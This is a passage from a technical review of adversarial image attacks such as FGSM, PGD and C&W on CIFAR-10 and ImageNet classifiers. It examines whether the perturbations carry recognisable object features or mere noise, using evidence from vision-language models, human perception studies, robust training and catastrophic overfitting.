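| Attacked classifier | FGSM, CLIP | FGSM, wavelet | C&W, CLIP | C&W, wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
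| Wide ResNet | 99.6% | 99.6% | 78.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet34 | 94.7% | 99.6% | 86.3% | 50.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2% | 96.0% | 77.3% | 50.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8% | 94.1% | 62.8% | 50.4% |

With CLIP, the results for DeepFool were within about 1.5 points of those for C&W. As in ConceptLens with ALBEF, FGSM is easy to detect, while C&W and DeepFool are harder. Here the sentences mention no object, and an estimate of pixel noise does about as well on FGSM as CLIP does. Noise alone can therefore produce the difference between attacks, which Chang and colleagues attribute to semantics.

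Krakover and colleagues explain the order by how the perturbations look. They compared the edges in each perturbation with the edges in the original photograph and found a stronger match for C&W and DeepFool. FGSM perturbations look more like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to.

CLIP still detects C&W attacks better than chance, while the noise estimate does not, so CLIP must respond to something besides plain noise. The experiment does not rule out a change in object concepts under FGSM, because Krakover and colleagues did not measure similarity to class names or test random noise of the same size as the perturbations.

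Their choice of sentences also gives a reason not to take a model's words literally. They chose the ten that worked best on a validation set. "An image with noise" separated clean from attacked images well, but "A noisy image", which means the same thing, hardly separated them at all. If CLIP's response depends that much on wording, a shift in ALBEF's score for "body" may not reflect a change in anything a person would mean by the word.

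### Does CLIP still recognise the object?

A more direct test is to have a vision-language model classify attacked images. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, made untargeted FGSM images on a ResNet-152 classifier and gave them to CLIP models with several different image encoders. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class description that matches it best. For comparison, they computed FGSM on CLIP itself. The table shows accuracies, and all attacks use a perturbation size of 8/255.

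| CLIP image encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, FGSM from ResNet-152 | ImageNet, FGSM on CLIP | CIFAR-10, FGSM from ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10, FGSM on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 59.9% | 53.2% | 5.9% | 61.4% | 35.3% |
| ResNet101 | 62.3% | 55.6% | 8.6% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 61.0% | 10.2% | 84.0% | 26.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 62.7% | 6.7% | 84.8% | 30.2% |

On ImageNet, FGSM images from the other network lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 2 to 7 points. These differences are approximate because the clean figures use the full validation set and the attacked ones a random 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the two vision transformers (ViT) still chose the correct class for about 84% of attacked images, so CLIP evidently still matched most pictures with the right object. Wang and colleagues do not list clean CIFAR-10 accuracy beside these figures, so we can't tell how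 much the attack lowered it.

This probably holds at 16/255 as well. For each image, Wang and colleagues also looked for the smallest FGSM perturbation from the other network that made CLIP misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, the median was 0.086 of the full pixel range, or about 22/255, for the ResNet50 encoder. For the two transformers, it was above 127/255, which would badly damage most photographs.

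Chang and colleagues' airplane result is compatible with this, because an FGSM image can be far enough from clean airplanes for a detector to flag it and still be closer to "airplane" than to "bird". However, Chang and colleagues kept only images that had fooled the attacked network, while Wang and colleagues also counted images on which the attack had failed. CLIP's accuracy on the successful attacks alone could be lower.

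Wang and colleagues did not include random noise at 8/255 either, but they tested CLIP on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise at five much greater strengths. Average accuracy with the ViT-B/32 encoder fell from 63.4% to 37.2%. Strong noise alone can therefore change which object CLIP matches with an image, so even a change of class in a second model would need to be compared with the effect of noise.

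The closest thing to a noise baseline comes from ordinary classifiers. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) passed attacked images between five ImageNet networks and found that random noise transferred much worse than gradient-based attacks. So the damage that a perturbation computed on one network does to another's predictions can depend on the perturbation's pattern. But these networks had all learned the same labels from the same photographs, so they are more likely to share weaknesses than a CIFAR-10 classifier and ALBEF are.

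Liu and colleagues also tested whether the second network made the same mistake. They chose target classes far in meaning from the true class, and when an attack was computed on a single network, other networks almost never predicted the target. If the perturbation had added recognisable features of the target, other networks should have predicted it more often. This result is compatible with the relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learned class information from many thousands of perturbed images, because a pattern can be consistent enough to learn from but too weak to change the output of a trained network. Attacks computed on several networks at once did make other networks predict the target, and some worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-tagging service with a different set of labels.

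### When the second model is fooled too

A shift in ALBEF could also mean that the attack partly works on ALBEF. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues started its image encoder from weights trained to classify ImageNet, so it may have learned some of the same fragile patterns as the attacked network. CLIP is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). In Wang and colleagues' test, FGSM computed on CLIP itself reduced its ImageNet accuracy to between 6% and 10% for the four encoders in the table, even though the photographs still showed the same objects.

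FGSM is particularly likely to cause this problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared several attacks on ImageNet networks and found that FGSM images transferred best, although FGSM was the least successful at fooling the network it targeted. ALBEF might react more to FGSM than to C&W because more of the attack transfers, even if neither attack changes the visible content.

*Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that attacks computed on CLIP move its image representations far from the clean ones, while weak random noise hardly moves them. If FGSM perturbations computed on a CIFAR-10 network shifted ALBEF's "airplane" score more than matched noise did, their noise-like texture could not fully explain the shift, but it might still come from a weakness that the two models share.

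## Can people see object features in the perturbations?

People are a more independent check than a vision-language model on whether a perturbation contains object features. Researchers have asked people to name the object in a magnified perturbation, and also tested whether adding a perturbation to a photograph changes what people report seeing.

### An average over 270 networks

Menn and colleagues suspected that the noise-like perturbation from a single network contains recognisable features. They thought these features are hard to see because gradients are noisy and each network learns only some of the features that identify an object. If so, averaging many networks' perturbations for the same image should cancel the noise and combine the partial features.

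They tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes such as "tree frog", "teapot" and "pizza". For each photograph, they made ten copies for each of 270 networks, added slightly different Gaussian noise to every copy, attacked them all, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. Their main attack was BIM, which repeats small FGSM steps. They ran it for 50 steps with an epsilon of 0.02 (about 5/255). They also used C&W and DeepFool, but not FGSM itself.

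The averaged perturbations showed outlines of objects, such as a shark or a frog. For BIM, 48 people each labelled a quarter of the averages, choosing from the 20 classes. Their accuracy was 80.7%, excluding the best and worst scorer for each quarter, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers had inverted the perturbations and rescaled them to the brightness and contrast of ordinary photographs.

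Nobody asked people to label the single-network perturbations. For that comparison, Menn and colleagues used VGG-16, a network they had left out of the average. The table shows how often it named the right class from the perturbation alone:

| Attack | Perturbation from one network | Average over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| C&W | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

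The outlines also appeared without the added noise, so the noise did not create them. They were fainter because each average then covered only a tenth as many perturbations. Two attacks that work by trial and error also produced the outlines, so they do not seem to be a by-product of gradients. These attacks were tested on fewer images (40 for one and 10 for the other) because computing a single averaged perturbation took about five hours with the faster attack and 80 with the slower one.

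Clipping, however, can create an outline by itself. Where a photograph is already at full brightness, clipping allows the attack only to darken it or leave it unchanged, so the shape of a white object appears in the perturbation. Menn and colleagues therefore did not clip. FGSM experiments normally use clipping, so experimenters should rule out this artefact before they interpret an outline as an object feature.

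The CIFAR-10 experiment averaged perturbations over 66 networks, using an epsilon of 0.03 (about 8/255) for BIM. The averages for a car and a bird resembled the objects' shapes, while the average for a dog mostly showed its face. Four test networks named the right class for 63% of the BIM averages, 46% of the C&W averages and 21% of the DeepFool averages. They named the right class for only 9% to 10% of single-network perturbations, no better than guessing. The human labelling test did not include CIFAR-10.

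### Masking and generation

Menn and colleagues describe two kinds of visible feature. One is masking, in which the perturbation is a faint negative of the object in the photograph. If networks recognise a shark partly by its dark fin against pale water, for example, masking reduces that contrast by lightening the fin and darkening the water. Masking appears mostly in untargeted attacks.

In generation, the perturbation adds features of another class, which is more common in targeted attacks. When Menn and colleagues used the C&W attack to make a Siamese cat classify as "tiger", the averaged perturbation made its fur more orange, its stripes stronger and its blue eyes orange. A hen targeted towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose pairs of similar classes.

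*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) had already described both masking and generation, and explained why generation is harder to see. Networks tend to identify a car by the same features, such as its tyres, so their masking patterns look alike. But there are many ways to make a car look more like a plane, and each network may add different features, which averaging can then cancel.

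The people who scored 80.7% were therefore recognising the object already in the photograph. If untargeted FGSM makes a network classify an airplane as a bird, masking would leave a faint negative of the airplane in the perturbation, but nothing a person would recognise as a bird.

A perturbation that looks like a negative of the photograph could simply reflect the strongest edges, whether or not they belong to the object. To test whether the object matters, Menn and colleagues reduced the averaged perturbations to their signs, as in FGSM, and applied them at an epsilon of 0.02 to either the object or the background. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean images correctly. Perturbing the object lowered accuracy to 32.2–37.0%, depending on the attack, while perturbing the background lowered it to 60.6–69.0%, even though the background covered more of the image. In the version without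 added noise, they raised epsilon to 0.1. Accuracy fell as low as 11.3% with the object perturbed, but never below 61.4% with the background perturbed.

Location clearly matters, but the object region included everything inside the outline, so fine texture on the frog's back may have contributed as much to the attack as the frog's shape. The test also used averaged perturbations, and Xu and colleagues' results for iterative FGSM suggest that a single network's perturbation may fall more on the background.

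### How much of one perturbation is shared?

Averaging favours whatever the networks have in common, even if it is a small part of each perturbation. Suppose the perturbation from network i is s + uᵢ, where s is the same for every network and uᵢ is peculiar to that one. The average over N networks is

s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N

If the individual parts are unrelated and equally long, the second term is √N times shorter than a single uᵢ, or about 16 times shorter for 270 networks. A shared pattern that makes up 1% of a single perturbation's squared length would then make up about 73% of the average's squared length. The outline of a frog could therefore dominate the average even if it is almost absent from each network's perturbation.

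The similarity between attacks gives a rough estimate of the actual share. Menn and colleagues compared perturbations from different attacks on a single network, ResNet-50, and found cosine similarities between 0.13 and 0.31 within the object region. If two perturbations have one pattern in common and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is roughly that pattern's share of their squared length, here 13% to 31%. Some of this is probably specific to ResNet-50, so the part shared with other networks is likely smaller. When perturbations were averaged over many networks, without added noise, the similarity rose to between 0.40 and 0.58.

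Menn and colleagues also compared how much damage the two kinds of perturbation do. They reduced both to signs at an epsilon of 0.02 and measured accuracy on ResNet-50, the network behind the single-network perturbations, and on three others:

| Added to the image | ResNet-50 | Average of three other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Random signs | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| BIM perturbation from ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 63.3% |
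| BIM perturbation averaged over 270 networks | 13.0% | 13.2% |

The averaged perturbation was far stronger on the three other networks, but on ResNet-50 itself, the perturbation with no recognisable object did more damage than the one with a visible outline. An attack on one network evidently does not need features that people can see, and plain FGSM is normally such an attack.

The single-network perturbation must still contain something that other networks respond to, since it lowered their accuracy by 18 points and random signs did not lower it at all. This may be a faint version of the object's outline, or a pattern that networks share and people cannot see.

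Object features are easier to see in perturbations of simple images. For handwritten digits, people can make out shapes in some single-network perturbations even without averaging. For the C&W attack, a test network correctly classified 46% of the single-network perturbations and 44% of the averaged ones, so averaging made no real difference.

### Do attacked photographs sway people?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people perturbed photographs for a fraction of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used weaker perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. Both groups designed their perturbations to fool several networks at once. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human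 Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) included perturbations from a single ordinary network, which are the closest of the three studies' perturbations to plain FGSM.

| Experiment | Networks attacked | Size of perturbation | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten together | 32/255 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 4 to 9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation |
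| Veerabadran and colleagues | Six together | 2/255 to 16/255 | Unlimited | At 2/255, 52% of choices followed the attack (chance: 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One ResNet-50 | Euclidean length up to 30 | 200 milliseconds | Very weak, with no pull towards the target class |

Elsayed and colleagues had 38 people choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". In the control images, the perturbation was flipped upside down, which keeps its statistics but breaks its alignment with the photograph. On two networks outside the attacked group, the flipped perturbation changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions, while the unflipped one succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbation, so graininess alone cannot explain the effect.

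However, the strong perturbation may have covered details that people needed. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this possibility because a cat-and-dog test with no time limit still gave an error rate of 13.5%, against 8.9% for the control. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem with a test that offers only wrong answers. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. At a perturbation size of 40/255, they chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the perturbation influenced which mistake they made.

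Attacking ten networks together probably made object features easier to see. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat photograph whose attacked version looks much less like a dog when they attack fewer networks. This is only one picture, and they chose it because the cat already looked somewhat like a dog, but it fits what Menn and colleagues found by averaging.

Elsayed and colleagues showed images only briefly, partly because this leaves little time for feedback between brain areas and so may make human vision more like a network that processes an image in one pass. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) casts doubt on that reasoning, because if people and networks already differ at an early stage, cutting off the later stages will not remove the difference.

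Veerabadran and colleagues avoided the time limit by showing two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, they might perturb one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then ask which looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and which looked more like a truck in others. Answers to both questions tended to follow the attack, which would not happen if people were just picking the more damaged picture. Across the four perturbation strengths, people followed the attack about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

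The effect is real but very small at low strength. A rate of 52% would result if the perturbation decided 4% of the choices and people guessed the rest. The choices of a network outside the attacked group matched the same perturbations 85.3% of the time. Even at 16/255, people made few mistakes when asked to name the object in a single attacked image.

These perturbations also differ from FGSM's in ways that probably make them more meaningful to people. Veerabadran and colleagues used many gradient-sign steps, rather than FGSM's one, and optimized the attack to work on rotated, resized and shifted copies of the image. A pattern that works across these changes and on six networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one network.

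Gaziv and colleagues asked people to sort images into nine animal classes. They limited perturbation size to 30, which is about 20/255 per value when spread evenly, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is larger than FGSM at 16/255. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 still hardly affected people's answers, whereas those from an adversarially trained one changed about 90% of them. The result for the ordinary network is the best available guide to FGSM on a standard classifier, but CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so a perturbation could obscure more of their detail.

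Reports of people making the same mistake as a network at 8/255 come from attacks on networks designed to resist attacks. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes a lecture audience that mostly mistook an attacked image of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain, as the network had. The demonstration was informal, with two images and a short list of possible answers. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the network and most of their judges chose the same wrong class for 39% of the CIFAR-10 images judged invalid.

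### Guessing the network's answer

People can sometimes guess how a network labelled an image, even when they would not have chosen that label themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some strange images and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects with high confidence. Given a choice between the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's 74% of the time.

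The other tests used images resembling television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects. None used a faint perturbation across a whole photograph, so they provide little direct evidence about FGSM. The noise patch, for instance, sometimes looked like a small version of the target object.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and argued that the original paper had overstated how much people agreed with the network. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, that share was about 90%, but a person needed only two matching answers out of 48 to be counted. On average, people agreed with the network on only 10% of the images, against 2% by chance.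 For the altered digits, where the attack could change up to 14% of the pixels, average agreement was 16%, against 11% by chance.

People's agreement with a network depended heavily on the wrong answers on offer. One pattern that the network classified as a volcano contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the alternatives look nothing like that, but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With such similar-looking alternatives, agreement over ten images fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. People had apparently been matching colours and simple shapes, which many classes share.

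People and networks can also disagree when the picture shows a clear object. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures designed to make a given network disagree with another, its label matched a person's choice only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time. Adversarially trained networks are the ones whose perturbations most affect people, so even a perturbation with visible object features does not show that the network divides objects into classes as people do.

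## Does the answer depend on the attack's strength and the network's training?

FGSM computes its gradient from a specific network, so the same image and epsilon can give very different perturbations for different networks. If the network has learned to resist attacks, the gradient tends to follow the object's outline. If it was trained on FGSM images, the perturbation can even help it classify the image correctly.

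### One large step or many small ones

FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising at the rate it has at the original image. In this invented example, a step of k/255 in the FGSM direction actually raises the loss by 0.5k − 0.03k²:

| Step | Rise that FGSM assumes | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 8/255 | 4.0 | 2.08 |
| 16/255 | 8.0 | 0.32 |

The loss peaks at a step of about 8/255. A single step of 16/255 overshoots the peak, and almost all of the increase in loss disappears. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can turn back near the peak and doesn't have to use all of epsilon.

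*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports a similar pattern for an ordinary ImageNet network. Two of the attacks below aimed at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The figures are the network's accuracy under attack:

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
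| Many steps, untargeted | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

When epsilon rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the one-step attack became slightly weaker, but the many-step attack on the same target improved until it succeeded almost every time. The untargeted attack with small steps improved much less, so taking many steps does not by itself guarantee a strong attack.

On CIFAR-10, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found that the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its perturbed version fell as epsilon grew. Mądry and colleagues found PGD perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a single FGSM step cannot do.

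At equal epsilon, FGSM and PGD differ in the length of their perturbations as well as the number of steps. FGSM moves nearly every input value by the full epsilon, which makes its perturbation as long as the limit allows. PGD can move many values by less than epsilon and still raise the loss more than FGSM does. These differences may explain part of the gap between the two attacks in Gorton and Lewis's feature counts and in Chang and colleagues' detection rates.

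A larger epsilon can also fool other networks more often while barely changing how often it fools the attacked one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, raising epsilon from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the number of images that fooled the attacked network by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled a second network by more than 20%. A semantic effect measured with a second model could likewise grow with epsilon even if the effect on the attacked network barely changes.

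### Why the gradients of robust networks look like objects

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) plotted the loss gradient at each pixel as an image. For ordinary networks, the images looked like noise. For adversarially trained networks, they followed edges and other features that people use to recognise the object. Researchers call gradients like those of the adversarially trained networks perceptually aligned.

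A linear score shows why adversarial training could have this effect. FGSM can change such a score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, so a network must keep that sum small to withstand the attack. Suppose a wing edge and a faint texture separate airplanes from birds equally well. Between the classes, 20 values differ by 100 brightness levels at the wing edge, and 2,000 values differ by one level in the texture. To separate the classes by one point, either cue needs a weight of 1/2,000 on each of its values. The absolute weights add up to 0.01 for the wing edge and 1 for the texture, so at an epsilon of 8 levels, FGSM can move the wing score by 0.08 and the texture score by 8. Adversarial training therefore discourages the network from relying on the texture, while ordinary training does not.

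Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer. As the network and the training set grow and epsilon shrinks, a close relative of adversarial training selects an optimal classifier that balances a small average sum of absolute gradient entries against low complexity. Penalizing this sum tends to push many gradient entries towards zero, which explains why the gradient pictures are sparse but not why the remaining entries trace a wing.

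*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation for the shapes. Natural photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Some small changes, such as lengthening a wing, keep an image within that part, while others, such as adding static, move it outside. If a network ignores the second kind of change, its gradient has to point along the first kind, so following the gradient alters the content of the picture. The paper also found that, on CIFAR-10, perceptual alignment rose up to an intermediate level of robustness and then fell.

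Methods other than adversarial training can also produce such gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, which combines a classifier's answers to many noisy copies of an image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse and found that training networks directly for aligned gradients made them more robust. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that more robust models generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients that attackers use to reconstruct training images.

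But an object-like gradient does not guarantee an object-like FGSM perturbation. If the gradient is 0.5 on a wing and 0.001 in the sky, a picture of the gradient shows the wing clearly. FGSM keeps only the signs, so it changes the sky as much as the wing, and the outline may disappear. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also notes that claims of alignment with human perception rest mostly on visual examples. Its own object-like adversarial images were made with PGD, using a much larger epsilon than in training.

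In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred or noisy images, with no gradient attack. Training on blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but hardly improved accuracy on noisy ones. When they compared clean and corrupted images using sparse autoencoders, the similarity between the two was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. A network can apparently become more tolerant of one kind of corruption without learning noticeably different features, but this provides little evidence about networks trained to resist FGSM or PGD.

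### When the attack misleads people too

If a robust network responds mainly to visible features, an attacker has to change visible features to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results support this. Their best network still classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, at 8/255. The three human judges correctly classified about 64% of the images that fooled the network, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the clean versions.

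Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. The network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class on 39% of these, or about 284 images. That is less than 3% of the 10,000 test images, even though the attack was stronger than FGSM and the network was exceptionally robust.

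The attack may not have caused all of the 727. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 test images without any attack, and some of those photographs may already have been ambiguous. The drop in the judges' accuracy still shows that the perturbations changed what people saw in many of the others.

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score to 79.49%. Fort, whose lecture audience made the same mistakes as a network, questions whether such cases should count as successful attacks. Perturbations add noticeable grain much more often than they change the object people see. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, people could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been perturbed at 8/255.

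Later work suggests that people and robust networks agree only partly. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, that used images on which two networks disagreed. People tended to agree with an adversarially trained network over an ordinary one, but when both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognisable. In Reznik and colleagues' own study, 17 robust ImageNet networks that were not used to create the images agreed with people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* likewise concludes from 18 networks that even highly robust ones remain far from human perception.

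### Label leaking

Training on FGSM images can produce the opposite result, a perturbation that makes an image easier to classify. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in two ways, at 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, yet PGD fooled it every time. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had found the same gain on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% under FGSM at 8/255, and named it label leaking. Its explanation has four steps:

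1. FGSM uses the true label to compute each training perturbation.
2. Because it takes only one step, the result is a simple and predictable pattern.
3. The network sees the pattern together with the true label throughout training and learns to recognise it.
4. An attacker who computes FGSM from the true label at test time adds the same kind of pattern, which gives the answer away.

The perturbation for an airplane image could then encode the label "airplane" without containing anything that looks like an airplane. The gain vanished when the attack took many steps or did not use the true label.

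An FGSM step can never lower the loss of a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, because that loss is convex in the input. For a step to lower the loss of a deep network, the loss has to rise close to the image, since the step follows the sign of the gradient, and then fall below its starting value before the step ends. Label leaking therefore depends on the same overshoot that weakens FGSM at a large epsilon.

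*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* attributes label leaking to the overshoot. After one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images became slightly negatively correlated at some small epsilons, so moving further in the original direction lowered the loss. Contrary to the ImageNet result, the paper also observed label leaking when the attack did not use true labels, which cannot be explained by the perturbation encoding the true label. The perturbation could encode the network's own prediction instead, but that would repeat the network's mistakes and so should not raise accuracy above the clean level.

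### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works at first. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to what can happen next, when the network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD but keeps its resistance to FGSM. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for an epsilon of 8/255 and varied how the training attack started and how far it stepped:

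| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The clean accuracies do not show which networks have collapsed. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which keeps FGSM's linear assumption more accurate. But in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

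In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused the collapse deliberately. They added a faint class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image and trained on FGSM images with epsilon at 4/255 or 6/255. Training on the original images does not collapse at these strengths. When the pattern was about as strong as epsilon, accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Much weaker patterns made no difference, and much stronger ones were enough by themselves for robust classification.

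They explain the collapse as follows:

1. The pattern is easy to learn but too weak to survive the attack, so the network combines it with features of the photograph.
2. Combining them makes the loss more curved around each image.
3. The curvature becomes so strong that FGSM's single step no longer finds damaging changes.
4. Without an effective attack in training, the network can drop the harder features and classify by the pattern alone.

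PGD training also increased the curvature at first, but its extra steps kept finding errors, and the curvature levelled off. With FGSM training, it ended up 100 times as high. As a control, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed anything in the photographs that overlapped with the added patterns. The network then had no need to combine the two, and the collapse did not occur.

Before the collapse, the FGSM perturbations partly matched the added patterns. Afterwards, they looked like high-frequency noise, even though the network now relied completely on the patterns. An FGSM perturbation can therefore be a poor guide to the features a network uses, and a noisy one does not prove that the network lacks meaningful features.

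Fine detail seems to contribute to the collapse on normal CIFAR-10 images too. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the images, FGSM training at 8/255 gave 47.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with zero on the originals. At 16/255, the network collapsed even with the high frequencies removed.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the event on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by saving the network every 100 batches, a batch being the group of images used for one weight update. Between two saved versions, three things changed:

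| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The two attacks now had nothing in common, even though both started from the same image and network. Pan also moved the network's weights gradually from a robust average of earlier versions to the collapsed version. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77%. Minimizing the training loss therefore did little to push the network back toward the robust version.

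Pan concludes that the training attack no longer has any effect, so the network is essentially training on clean images. That can explain why accuracy under FGSM rises to the clean level, but not why it went 4.8 points above it in Mądry and colleagues' network, where the perturbation must have helped. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger instead of the rest of the image. The noisy appearance that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe is compatible with such a trigger.

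### Expected effects by epsilon and training

The table gives the likely effect of FGSM on CIFAR-10 images. "Experiment" means someone has measured the effect with FGSM on CIFAR-10, "partly" means some of the evidence comes from other attacks or datasets, and "inference" means no direct test supports the entry.

| Training of the attacked network | Epsilon | Expected effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
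| Ordinary | 8/255 | Wrong labels, with class information that people rarely see | Partly: the class information comes from PGD tests |
| Ordinary | 16/255 | More grain and a shift in a second model's concept scores, but perhaps few extra errors | Partly: the concept shift has no noise control, and the error rates come from ImageNet |
| PGD images | 8/255 | Fewer errors, and features of another object in a small share of images | Partly: the error rate comes from FGSM, the object features from AutoAttack |
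| PGD images | 16/255 | Partly altered objects in some images | Partly: example images, without a count for FGSM |
| FGSM images, before collapse | 8/255 | Patterns that reflect features the network uses | Inference from added patterns and a smaller epsilon |
| FGSM images, after collapse | 8/255 | Little damage, and sometimes higher accuracy than on clean images | Experiment |
| FGSM images, after collapse | 16/255 | Probably the same as at 8/255 | Inference: experiments show only the collapse under PGD |

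## How can a CIFAR-10 experiment separate a semantic shift from a noise effect?

Chang and colleagues had no noise control, so they could not tell whether the concept shift they found came from the attack's pattern or from noise alone. A reader with a trained classifier and a few vision-language models can separate these causes by perturbing each photograph in several ways at the same epsilon.

### The procedure

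1. Train an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and compute an FGSM perturbation for every test image at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Keep the attacks that fail.
2. Make control versions of each image at the same epsilon, starting with matched random noise.
3. Score every version with several judge models, meaning vision-language models such as ALBEF or CLIP that played no part in the attack. Use the same ten sentences throughout, one for each class.
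4. For each image, subtract the change in score under the control from the change under FGSM.

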